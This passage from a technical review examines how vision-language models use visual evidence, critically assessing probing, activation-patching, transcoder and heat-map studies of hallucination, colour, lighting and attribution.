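Zhang tested six open VLMs on three benchmarks: POPE, MMVP (fine visual distinctions) and HallusionBench (illusions, charts and diagrams). Software picked out the main noun phrase in each question, located the matching object and blurred it. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 40% and 97% of questions had an index below 0.05. The models did make some use of the pictures. In a sample of 200 questions given to Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the object left 41.5% below 0.05, but blurring the whole picture left only 6%.

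Zhang tested whether the encoders had encoded the blur, using 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had a low index. A linear probe on each VLM's encoder distinguished the blurred pictures from the originals with 72–79% accuracy, but the VLMs' top answer changed on only 2–11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the encoders carry the information and the language models do not pass it on.

The probe, however, detects blur, and the questions aren't about blur. A VLM asked whether a dog is present can encode that the dog is blurred and still correctly answer "yes", because a blurred dog is often recognisable. Even when the dog is unrecognisable, a lead and a water bowl may support the same answer.

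Another problem is that many POPE questions are about absent objects, which have no relevant region to blur. The software still found a region for more than 97% of all POPE questions, so it must often have blurred something else. A faithful model would still answer "no" in those cases. Zhang doesn't report separate figures for present and absent objects.

The size of the reported gap is also misleading. Zhang subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and gets 0.66 to 0.71 for the six models. But a probe with chance accuracy, paired with a model that never changed its answer, would have a gap of 0.50. Qwen3-VL-8B rarely changes its answers partly because the test questions were selected based on its own low index.

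If a low index meant that a model had ignored evidence it needed, we would expect more errors on questions with a low index. On the three benchmarks, the region-blur index predicted errors poorly, with an AUC between 42% and 59%, where 50% is chance. A whole-image version of the index did better in two categories of MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, its AUC was 85% on mathematics and 87% on science, but these figures come from only 34 and 46 questions.

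A more decisive test would use a probe for the fact in question and an edit that reverses the answer. For example, we could render a kettle in steel and then in plastic, with the same shape and lighting, and apply a steel-or-plastic probe trained on other scenes. If the probe's answer changed correctly and the VLM's didn't, that would show that the encoder recorded the difference but the language model failed to use it. If neither changed, the encoder would be the most likely source of the failure. An equally large change to the wall behind the kettle should change neither answer. The same design would work for lighting, with the lamp moved from left to right.

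*See, Think, Use* (2026) uses counterfactual pairs without access to the model's activations. It has the VLM mark what it sees with boxes, then checks whether the VLM's answers follow those boxes from one picture to the other. The answers followed the boxes in tests on object presence, natural images and mathematics. This is some evidence against a general failure to use what the model sees, although a test based on the model's own boxes can't detect information that the encoder records but the model never expresses.

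### Probes for the fact itself

Several studies have tested a probe and a VLM on the same fact, mostly in simple geometry. *Anchored, Not Graded* tested judgments of whether a folded surface was a ridge or a valley, and *Sophon* (2026) tested judgments of direction. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on which numbered dot a line pointed to.

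| Study | Fact | Probe on visual features | Full VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anchored, Not Graded* | Ridge or valley | 96% correct | About 50% correct |
| *Sophon* | Direction | 83–85% correct | 35–55% correct |
| *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* | Dot indicated by a line | Off by 0.71 dots | Off by 4.22 and 5.60 dots on two questions |

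The pattern goes back at least to *Vision language models are blind* (2024), where probes on two small VLMs solved tasks about two circles and crossing lines with at least 99.47% accuracy. The gaps between the probes' accuracy and the models' own answers are large, and the tasks ask the right kind of question. But the pictures are artificial, and fine-tuning can close the gap in *Sophon*, as it largely did for surface slant, so part of the difference may come from the probe's training on the task.

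*Encoded but Unused* is the most relevant study for materials and colours, and covers colour, material and shape in about 6,000 photographs. Its probe reads the visual tokens inside the language model's layers, so it doesn't test the encoder separately. At each layer, the researchers used the model's output stage to rank vocabulary words by how well they fit a token, a method called the logit lens. For a yellow car, they checked how often "yellow" ranked above the other colour words among the tokens in the car's region. A classifier combined the results from all layers, and a second probe checked for evidence of the car itself.

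The combined probe had an AUC of 95% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 91% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for the probe's mistakes, the researchers calculated a lower bound by adding noise to the object:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (that share after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that this share rose to about 69% with noise, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 ≈ 0.775. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

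The bound assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. Learned associations could violate this assumption. If a visual token records "banana" but not its colour, the language model's layers may still rank "yellow" highly, because bananas are usually yellow. Noise can hide the banana as well as its colour, so the probe might more often find nothing in the noisy picture than when only the colour is missing. Unusually coloured objects would be a better test.

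In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an image conflicts with what a VLM has learned to expect, such as a blue banana that it calls yellow. Across ten VLMs, they found that the models encoded the visual evidence as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. This makes it more convincing that the colour information is present but unused, since an association with bananas wouldn't favour "blue".

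The researchers also give the probe in *Encoded but Unused* the object's location, which the VLM has to find itself. The model may therefore have failed to find some of the "unused" evidence. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the object's region, it corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but most errors remained.

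The evidence on lighting is much weaker. On rendered faces, Chen's probe could read light direction from Qwen3.5-27B's layers, but the model gave poor advice on where to put a lamp, scoring 0.8% on a measure on which Chen's system scored 96.2%. However, choosing where to put a new lamp takes more than knowing where the existing light comes from. For a fair comparison, we would have to ask the model for the same light direction that the probe predicts.

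### How visual information changes from layer to layer

Evidence could also disappear on its way through the language model. At each layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for every token. The key helps determine how much other tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tested what information the values of visual tokens contain in three VLMs, using six tasks that involved outlining objects and matching points between pictures or video frames.

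In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the values became better at outlining objects up to layers 14 and 15, then much worse. They became better at matching points in layers 7 to 10, then steadily worse. So for at least some layers, the language model improved on the features it received.

The encoder had also changed during the VLM's training. On one outlining task, the original SigLIP encoder scored 59.1, the VLM's retrained version 51.1 and the best values inside the language model 54.6. On matching points between different objects, the scores were 41.6, 36.9 and 46.1. So the language model recovered part of the loss on the first task and scored higher than the original encoder on the second. Since the researchers read the retrained encoder's output after the connector, we can't tell whether the retraining or the connector caused the loss. They also picked the best values from all layers and attention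 heads, which favours the language model.

The later decline doesn't prove that the answer lost access to the information, because the question's tokens may already have copied what they need by then. In *Sophon*, the direction signal survived to the position from which the model produces its answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) places the bottleneck in the language model's ability to interpret visual features. Probes of those features at every layer had accuracy similar to the encoder's. A change in format can make information harder to read at one layer without destroying it, so *Seen but Unsaid* warns against adding up differences between layers as if they were losses. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also compares VLMs' answers with probes of the encoder, the connector and the language model's output.

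Liu and colleagues also compared individual answers with what they could read from the values. The table, calculated from their results, shows the four combinations.

| Task | Both right | Only the values right | Only the VLM right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points | 33.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 56.5% |
| Art style | 47.8% | 33.3% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Visual similarity | 72.6% | 18.5% | 6.7% | 2.2% |

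They emphasise the 33.3% for art style as information that the model had but didn't express. But the questions had two options, and the VLM got 46.2% of them wrong. A random read-out would have been right on about half of those, or 23% of all questions, so the 33.3% is about 10 points above chance.

They also treat the small share of questions that only the VLM got right as a sign that the values are important, but that share has to be small when the values are rarely wrong. On visual similarity, the values were wrong for 8.9% of the questions, and the VLM got three quarters of those right. None of these tasks tests lighting or materials directly.

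### Failing to see or failing to know

A model may also see what is in the picture but lack a fact it needs. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separated this failure from a failure to see, using questions about plants, animals, celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The study excluded every question that any of its four VLMs could answer from a blank white picture.

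The researchers first checked whether the model could recognize what was in the picture. For a picture of a moth, for example, the model had to answer "yes" when asked whether it was a Pale Tussock Moth and "no" for three randomly chosen alternatives of the same general kind. If the model passed but had answered the original question wrongly, the researchers asked that question again with the moth's name in it. Success on the second attempt meant the model had stored the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture. The ranges in the table cover the four VLMs.

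| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | At most 20.8% | At most 34.9% |
| Failed the recognition check | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Correct only once the question gave the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Wrong even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Missing knowledge appears to be the most common problem, but the recognition check may be too easy. In the paper's example, a model confirmed that the image showed a Pale Tussock Moth, then placed the moth's native range on the east coast of North America instead of in Europe and Asia. It may have confused the moth with a similar American one. Asking the model to rule out three random insects wouldn't reveal that confusion, but asking it to rule out three closely related moths might. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the check with too coarse a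 representation, and they don't treat their labels as the true causes of errors.

They then trained probes to predict the outcomes before the model wrote its answer. One probe had to distinguish entities the model never recognised from entities it stopped recognising after the researchers degraded the picture. It scored 97.0, against 31.4 for random guessing. But the second group contained only degraded pictures, so the probe could succeed by detecting the damage, just as Zhang's probe detected blur. It was much harder to predict whether the model didn't know a fact or knew it but failed to recall it, with a score of 53.5 against 49.8 for guessing.

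The study covers named entities and facts about them, but its method could apply to lighting. A model that can identify which way a shadow falls may still fail to infer that the light comes from the opposite side. Giving it the shadow's direction in words would show whether it can make that inference from text.

### When the language model makes up for weak visual features

A language model can also do some of the visual work itself. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied LLaVA-type VLMs that use the CLIP encoder. They chose a part of an animal or person, such as a cat's ear, and stopped its patches from exchanging information with the rest of the picture. They did this in the encoder, in the language model or in both. They then used the logit lens to see how highly the word "ear" ranked for those patches:

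score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

A word ranked eighth in a vocabulary of 32,000 scores 0.80, and the models averaged about that or higher without any blocking. Blocking the exchange only in the language model made little difference. When the researchers blocked it only in the encoder, the score largely recovered as the patches passed through the language model's layers. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model caused a large drop.

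An encoder probe may fail on an ear's patches because they lack context that the language model can supply later. When the probe is wrong and the VLM is right, the VLM's answer is therefore not necessarily a lucky guess.

The experiment doesn't show that a language model can restore information missing from the whole picture. The other patches still exchanged information normally in the encoder, so the language model could infer from them that the animal was a cat. That might raise the ranks of "ear", "tail" and "paw" together. If nine such words filled the top nine places, each would score at least 0.79, even if the model couldn't identify the specific part. Comparing the right part's rank with those of the cat's other parts would test whether the model identified the part or only the animal.

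The language model may be less able to compensate when the question is about lighting. Identifying an animal as a cat helps it predict ears, but identifying a room as a kitchen does little to help it predict which side the lamp is on.

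## Which internal components cause a given answer?

A probe can show that a VLM's activations encode the colour of a kettle, but not that the model's answer depends on that information. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. The main method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another run.

### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

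Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, and we ask a VLM whether there is a dog in the picture.

1. **Clean run:** the model receives the original photograph and gives "yes" a probability of 0.80. We save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** we add heavy noise to the photograph and ask again. The probability of "yes" falls to 0.20.
3. **Restored run:** we use the noisy photograph again, but at layer 12 we replace the activations of the tokens that cover the dog with the ones we saved. The later layers then work from this mixture, and the probability of "yes" comes out at 0.65.

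recovered share = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.75

Restoring those tokens brought back three quarters of the lost probability. Repeating the third run for other tokens and layers gives a map of where the information lies. The shares of probability recovered needn't add up to 1, because the same information passes through many layers in turn, and restoring it at any of them can recover the answer.

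The choice of scale can change the result. If the three probabilities are 0.999, 0.50 and 0.90, the recovered share is 0.80 when calculated from the probabilities but 0.32 when calculated from their log-odds. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between two answers' logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, while other studies use the probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that such choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

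The direction of copying also matters. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), copying clean activations into a corrupted run helps test whether a component is sufficient for the answer, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run helps test whether it is necessary. A component can be sufficient without being necessary if another one carries the same information. An unchanged answer is therefore only weak evidence that a component lacks the relevant information, since the component may hold one of several copies, although *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, takes an unchanged answer to mean that the information was encoded elsewhere.

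If a VLM receives the image only at its first layer, replacing every token's activations at a later layer with those from another run must reproduce that run's answer, because the remaining layers have no other input. Replacing only the last token's activations after the final layer must likewise reproduce that run's next word. Because these results are guaranteed, replacing smaller sets of activations is more informative.

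### Why noise and matched images can disagree

Noise removes everything in the picture. If restoring a component's activations raises the probability of "dog", they may carry information about the dog itself or about the sofa and living room, which make a dog more likely. A matched counterfactual image would show the same room with a cat on the sofa. Both runs would include the room, so copying activations between them could transfer only what differs. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaced noise with pairs of meaningful images, such as a puppy and a goat. If the images in a pair also have different backgrounds, a patch can transfer the background too.

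Noise can also make a model process the image in an unusual way. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of images that had different correct answers to the same question. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one image but replaced the activations of the question's tokens, at every layer, with those from the other image's run, so the image tokens supported one answer and the question's tokens supported the other. The table shows how often the model gave the answer supported by the question's tokens.

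| Task | Coloured shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

To name objects, the model read the answer directly from the image tokens, but to compare positions, it first moved the information into the question's tokens and read it from there. When the researchers blocked the direct route or used corrupted inputs, the model switched to the route through the question and maintained its performance. Someone using only those methods could have mistaken this fallback for the normal route.

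The normal route can also change with the prompt. Giving the model a list of possible answers made it rely more on the question's tokens when naming objects. Salazar and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images, so their results describe only how it reaches correct answers.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used matched images to study colour, a surface property. They gave nine VLMs an image of a blue banana but replaced all the activations at one layer with those from an image of a yellow banana. This changed 60–84% of answers from the altered colour to the usual one. They treat this as evidence that the layer controls the answer, but replacing every token's activations at any layer makes the rest of the run identical to the yellow banana's.

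The paper's smaller patches are better evidence. Replacing only the image tokens changed 51–84% of answers, compared with 0–2% for only the text tokens and 0–1% for only the last token. At the layers tested, the colour information was therefore still mainly in the image tokens. The paper concludes that patching the last token doesn't work for VLMs, but it could work at a later layer, once the colour information has reached that token.

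The paper also gives too much weight to the fact that no answer changed from "yellow" to "blue". Activations from a yellow banana could hardly have caused that change. The relevant test would be to copy the blue banana's activations into the yellow banana's run. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches in both directions, but between two instructions about the same altered image, one asking for the visible colour and the other for the usual one. This tests how the instruction takes effect, not how the colour gets from the image to the answer.

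### Tracing objects through the language model

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, ran the noise version of the test on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They took 500 photographs and asked about objects that were present, recording the probability of "yes". They then restored one component at a time:

- the output of attention, which moves information between tokens,
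- the output of the feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token separately, or
- the hidden state, which is the running total of everything computed for a token so far.

They did this at each of 32 layers for seven groups of tokens. Three groups were the visual tokens before, on and after the object. Three were parts of the question, including the object's name. The seventh was the final token, where the model produces its answer. That makes 3 × 32 × 7 = 672 combinations per model.

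The last token's attention output in the middle layers strongly affected the answer. Around layer 15, this token also began to attend much more to the object's visual tokens and its name. The MLPs mattered first at the object's visual tokens, then at its name in the question, and finally at the last token. Li and colleagues infer that the middle layers gather information about the object from the picture and the question. The hidden states showed a similar shift from visual tokens to the last token, but the later part of this shift is almost guaranteed because the answer is read from the last token.

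The correct answer to every question was "yes", so a component that only makes the model more inclined to answer "yes" would look like one that carries information about the object. Asking about absent objects under the same noise would distinguish the two.

The researchers then used the map to change the models. They took the final token's attention and MLP outputs from the three layers with the highest recovered shares and added them to the outputs of later layers, giving more weight to outputs from layers with higher shares. The table shows accuracy on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if a named object is in the picture. Its adversarial version asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture.

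| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adversarial POPE | 78.96% | 85.17% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Adversarial POPE | 81.03% | 84.83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Adversarial POPE | 81.19% | 85.67% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | POPE | 88.49% | 89.04% |
| InternVL2-8B | POPE | 86.67% | 87.69% |

The two newer models gain much less, although they started with higher scores. With LLaVA-1.5, applying the change only to the first ten layers lowered accuracy slightly, to 78.46%, and applying it only to the last ten raised accuracy to just 80.42%. These results support the finding that the middle layers matter. The precise recovered shares matter less, since accuracy was still 84.42% without the weighting.

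### Influential tokens outside the object

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced the vision encoder instead. They began with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They added noise to the image, restored one token at one layer, and calculated how much of the matching score this recovered. They then checked whether the most influential tokens covered the object that the phrase described.

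Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much a token's patch overlaps the box around the object. It is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Over 100 examples, the correlation between influence and IoU was only 0.062. In six larger vision-language models, with two kinds of corruption, the correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

These figures are less striking than they seem, because IoU is a poor measure for a single patch. A patch that lies wholly inside a box 20 times its size has an IoU of only 1/20, or 0.05. The token in the paper's main example, which has a recovered share of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049, could therefore be entirely inside the box.

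The correlation can also be low when all the influence lies on the object. Suppose 100 of a picture's 576 patches are inside the box and only one of them has any influence. Because the other 99 have none, the correlation would be only about 0.09, which is as high as any in the study. Measuring the share of the total influence that falls inside the box would avoid this problem.

Still, several of the most influential tokens didn't overlap the box. The model may have used the background to guess what was in the picture, which would make its answer unfaithful to the evidence. Or the encoder may have moved information about the shirt into a token whose patch shows the wall. In that case, the answer could still be faithful, since it would depend on the shirt.

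Encoders do move information in this way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count objects. The researchers copied an object's token from one picture into another, and the predicted count changed to match the source picture only when they did this in the final layers. By then, a single object's token apparently carried information about the whole picture's object count.

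In CLIP, the correlation between influence and the object's location was low throughout and rose slightly in the later layers. If movement were the whole explanation, we might expect the correlation to start high and then fall. But restoring one early token in a noisy picture supplies only a small piece of the object, so the test may be too insensitive in the early layers to rule this out.

We could settle this with two images that differ only in the shirt's color, blue in one and red in the other. The wall patches would be identical at the encoder's input, so if copying a wall token at a later layer from one image to the other changed the match with "blue shirt", the token's information must have come from the shirt. To test whether the model relies on the background, we would change the wall and leave the woman unchanged.

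### Attention heads that copy the prompt

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for components that make a model follow the user's words over the picture. The researchers gave three VLMs photographs of countable objects with prompts that overstated the number, such as "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" when there were three. The models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but with more objects they increasingly repeated the number in the prompt, in up to 80–90% of cases. For example, they would describe fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

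Some deference to the user is reasonable when a model is uncertain. Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro tended to follow the prompt more on pictures where they were less certain of their own count, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.46 respectively, but the correlation for LLaVA-OneVision was only 0.10. However, a model that is uncertain whether a picture shows nine or ten cats has no good reason to answer fifty-nine.

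To find the cause, the researchers disabled attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens. They disabled a head by replacing its output at every token with its average output over all tokens, which removes what is specific to each token but keeps the output at a typical size. They tested the heads one at a time, then disabled the most effective ones together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

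| Response to the misleading prompt | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's number, all heads active | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Prompt's number, random heads disabled | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Prompt's number, selected heads disabled | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, all heads active | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True number, random heads disabled | 48.5% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
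| True number, selected heads disabled | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The random heads had little effect, so the result is specific to the selected ones. Many of these heads are in the first layer of the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share their top two heads and five of their top ten. This suggests that the copying comes mainly from the language model.

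The same heads also affected answers about colour. When a prompt mentioned a "purple banana" but the image showed a yellow one, disabling the heads reduced the share of answers that accepted the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. With the heads disabled, 79% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers gave the true colour and 16% named no colour.

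These heads may resolve conflicts between the prompt and the picture in favour of the prompt, or they may have a simpler role, such as passing the number or colour in the prompt to later layers. In the second case, a model without them might no longer register "four" and would have to count. The researchers checked that the models could still repeat a sentence about an object, and scores on POPE and a broader benchmark changed by less than two points. But neither check required the model to use a number from the prompt, as the question "Are there more than four waterlilies?" would. If the model could still answer that question without the heads, they would be more likely to have a specific role in copying false claims.

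Disabling heads can also damage a model. Qwen2-VL corrected 67% of the answers that had followed the prompt when its top three heads were disabled, but only 3% when its top ten were disabled. All three models have about 7 billion parameters, and the relevant heads may be different in larger models.

### Tracing computation with transcoders

Attention heads are units that the model already has. A transcoder, like an SAE, learns its own set of features, few of which are active at a time. An SAE uses its features to reconstruct the activations it receives. A transcoder receives an MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output:

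f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), predicted output = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so f lists how strongly each feature is active. If a feature turns on for furry texture and its output raises the probability of "dog", the transcoder captures a step in the computation, while an SAE would capture only the step's input or result. Researchers can link such steps across layers into a graph that leads from image patches to a word. The links between tokens still pass through attention, which the transcoder doesn't break down.

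In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for every layer of Gemma 3-4B, a small open VLM from Google. Each transcoder had 40,960 features, of which at most 64 could be active at a time. For each word in a caption, they estimated an image patch's importance by multiplying each feature's strength by its influence on the word's score and adding up the products. They did the same with SAEs.

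The patch-ablation test removes the ten patches with the highest scores and measures how far the word's probability falls. In the paper's examples, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the probability more than removing the SAE's, and the transcoder's patches fitted the word better. The paper doesn't report an average over a test set, so these examples may not be typical. The test also needs a comparison with random patches near the object, since removing any ten patches from a dog could make "dog" less likely.

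The control used photographs paired with questions that need no image, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches made almost no difference, but the same should be true of any patches when the question is a sum, so this doesn't show that the transcoder chooses patches well. The graphs also contained few connections between the picture and the answer, which is more relevant.

The researchers then tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of the graphs. They used 150 of Gemma's answers, which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated (100) or correct (50). A simple classifier used five measurements of each graph, including how far apart the linked tokens were and how evenly the activity was spread over features. Its AUC was 0.68, meaning that if one hallucinated and one correct answer were picked at random, it would give the hallucinated one a higher hallucination score 68%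 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The classifier's balanced accuracy was 60%, which is too low for checking individual answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and the classifier catches 60% of the hallucinations and clears 60% of the correct answers. It would flag 60 hallucinations and 360 correct answers, so only one flag in seven would be right. The AUC is also uncertain by roughly 0.09 in either direction because there were so few examples.

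The classifier gave the most weight to the distance between linked tokens, which could depend on the length of the question or answer rather than on how the model uses the picture. Comparing this classifier with one that received only those lengths would show whether the graphs add any information.

### Patching for light, shadows and materials

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have patched a VLM's activations to find out how it judges light direction, shadows or materials. The banana experiment comes closest for surfaces. For scene geometry, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) changed an image generator's internal representations of depth and of which areas are in the foreground. It adjusted the activations until a probe's output matched the desired layout, then checked whether the new picture matched too. The results suggest that the foreground representation affects the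 output, but the study tested a generator rather than a VLM and did not use patching.

A patching study of light could use two renders of the same room, one lit from the left and the other from the right, with a vase that casts a shadow in each. We would ask a VLM where the light comes from. In the run with light from the right, we would replace the tokens covering the areas where the shadow falls in either render with those from the other run, and measure how far the answer moved towards "left". We would do the same for the vase, the walls, the question and the last token, at every layer and in both directions. To isolate the cast shadow, we would repeat this with a pair in which only the shadow differs. The shadow composites by Morita and colleagues could supply such pairs from real photographs, provided that only the shadow rotates.

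Two controls would guard against false conclusions. Replacing the same number of tokens from an unchanged part of the wall should have no effect, provided this is done before the encoder mixes information between patches. Replacing the shadow's tokens also shouldn't change the answer to "What object is on the table?" To test judgments about materials, the pair of images could show a kettle rendered in steel and in plastic under the same light.

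Patching requires a model that can already do the task. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.52 for one picture and 0.50 for the other, the denominator of the recovered share is 0.02, and an accidental change of 0.01 would count as recovering half of the effect. Most VLMs are close to this when they have to infer the light's direction without a visible shadow. Patching would therefore work better at first on reading the direction of a visible shadow, which several models do well.

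Researchers might also patch only the part of an activation that a probe identifies as light direction, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can mislead. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for light from the left and −1 for light from the right, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 in both cases, but raising it to 1 would make the model answer "left". If the probe's direction weights both numbers equally, patching along it from a left-lit image into a right-lit one raises the second number to 1. The model then answers "left", even though its normal answer comes from somewhere else.

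Now suppose we patch along the diagonal between the two numbers, copying that component from the left-lit run, (1, 0), into the right-lit run, (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the model answers "left" because the patch raised the second number, which was 0 in both unpatched runs. Before concluding that the model uses this direction, we would have to check that the part the later layers respond to also differs between the unpatched runs.

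## Do heat maps and written reasons show what the model used?

People who want to know why a VLM called a kettle "steel" tend to look at a heat map or ask the model for its reasons, and rarely patch its activations. A heat map colours each part of the photograph by its supposed importance. Both heat maps and written reasons can look convincing when they are wrong, so researchers have developed ways to check them.

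### How attention and gradients become heat maps

An attention map uses weights that the language model computes while writing its answer. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages these weights over all the heads in a layer, keeps those for the visual tokens and lays them over the matching patches of the image. If a patch on the kettle's spout has a weight of 0.02 and a patch of wall has 0.001, the spout appears 20 times as important as the wall. A variant called attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to follow information from the input to the answer.

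The map shows how much the model drew on each visual token, but not what information it took or whether that information affected the answer. The spout's token may also carry information that the vision encoder moved there from the window.

A gradient map starts from the score of the answer, S, and measures how sensitive it is to each pixel x:

importance of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.002, the pixel's importance is 0.2. This measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from that of removing the whole spout. Grad-CAM, a common variant, uses the gradients at an inner layer to weight that layer's feature maps, then adds the maps together. Gradient relevancy methods multiply attention weights by their gradients, so a patch counts only if the model attended to it and that attention affected the score.

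Occlusion needs neither attention nor gradients. It greys out one patch at a time and records how far the answer's probability falls.

### Randomising the model's weights

If a heat map reflects what a model has learned, replacing the model's weights with random numbers should change the map. If the map still traces the outline of a kettle in the photograph, it reflects the photograph rather than what the model learned, much like the output of an edge detector. A related test is to train the model on shuffled labels and see whether the map changes.

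Adebayo and colleagues introduced these sanity checks in 2018. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts their finding that heat-map methods can be insensitive to the model's weights or to the labels, which people can't discover by looking at the maps. In a later benchmark, Hooker and colleagues removed the most highlighted features and retrained the models. Several methods did about as well as a random ranking of features.

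No published study appears to have repeated the weight test on current VLMs. Passing it would be only a minimum requirement, because a heat map could change completely when the weights change and still highlight parts of the image the model didn't use.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The other main check is to remove the highlighted region and ask the question again. Suppose a VLM choosing between "steel" and "plastic" for the kettle photograph gives "steel" a probability of 0.90. We divide the photograph into 16 squares. Map A ranks two squares with reflections highest, and map B ranks two on the handle highest.

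| Squares greyed out | Probability of "steel" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| Map A's top two | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Map B's top two | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Two random squares, on average | 0.83 | 0.07 |

Deleting map A's squares changes the answer to "plastic", while deleting map B's squares has no more effect than deleting random squares. Map B might still be right, because the kettle's body may supply enough evidence when the handle is hidden. An insertion test can reveal this. It adds the highlighted pixels to an empty picture and checks whether the handle alone restores a high probability of "steel".

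*AnswerMap* (2026) ran a deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B, using 400 questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and 800 about everyday scenes (GQA). It divided each image into 64 cells, greyed out the eight that a heat map ranked highest, and counted how many correct answers changed.

The paper also proposes its own map, which divides the image into eight rows and eight columns. The model is shown each row and each column separately and asked whether it contains what the question is about. A cell's importance is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column.

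| Map | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient relevancy | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The attention maps did no better than random cells on GQA. One likely reason is that models give a lot of attention to a few "sink" tokens that have little to do with the question. Blurring the cells instead of greying them out gave almost the same results on TextVQA, so the grey squares don't explain the ranking.

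Deleting the regions highlighted by even the best map changed fewer than a quarter of the answers on GQA. Some questions may have had evidence in several places, and the model may have answered others from a prior. A heat map highlights something even when the model answered from a prior and no region mattered. A map also scores well on the deletion test if it marks the right region, however that region was found. For example, a person who outlined the words on a shop sign would score well on TextVQA without knowing anything about the model.

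Attention can pass this test in some models. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) presents a VLM with a component that selects image regions. Masking the regions that component attended to cut accuracy on one benchmark from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%.

### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

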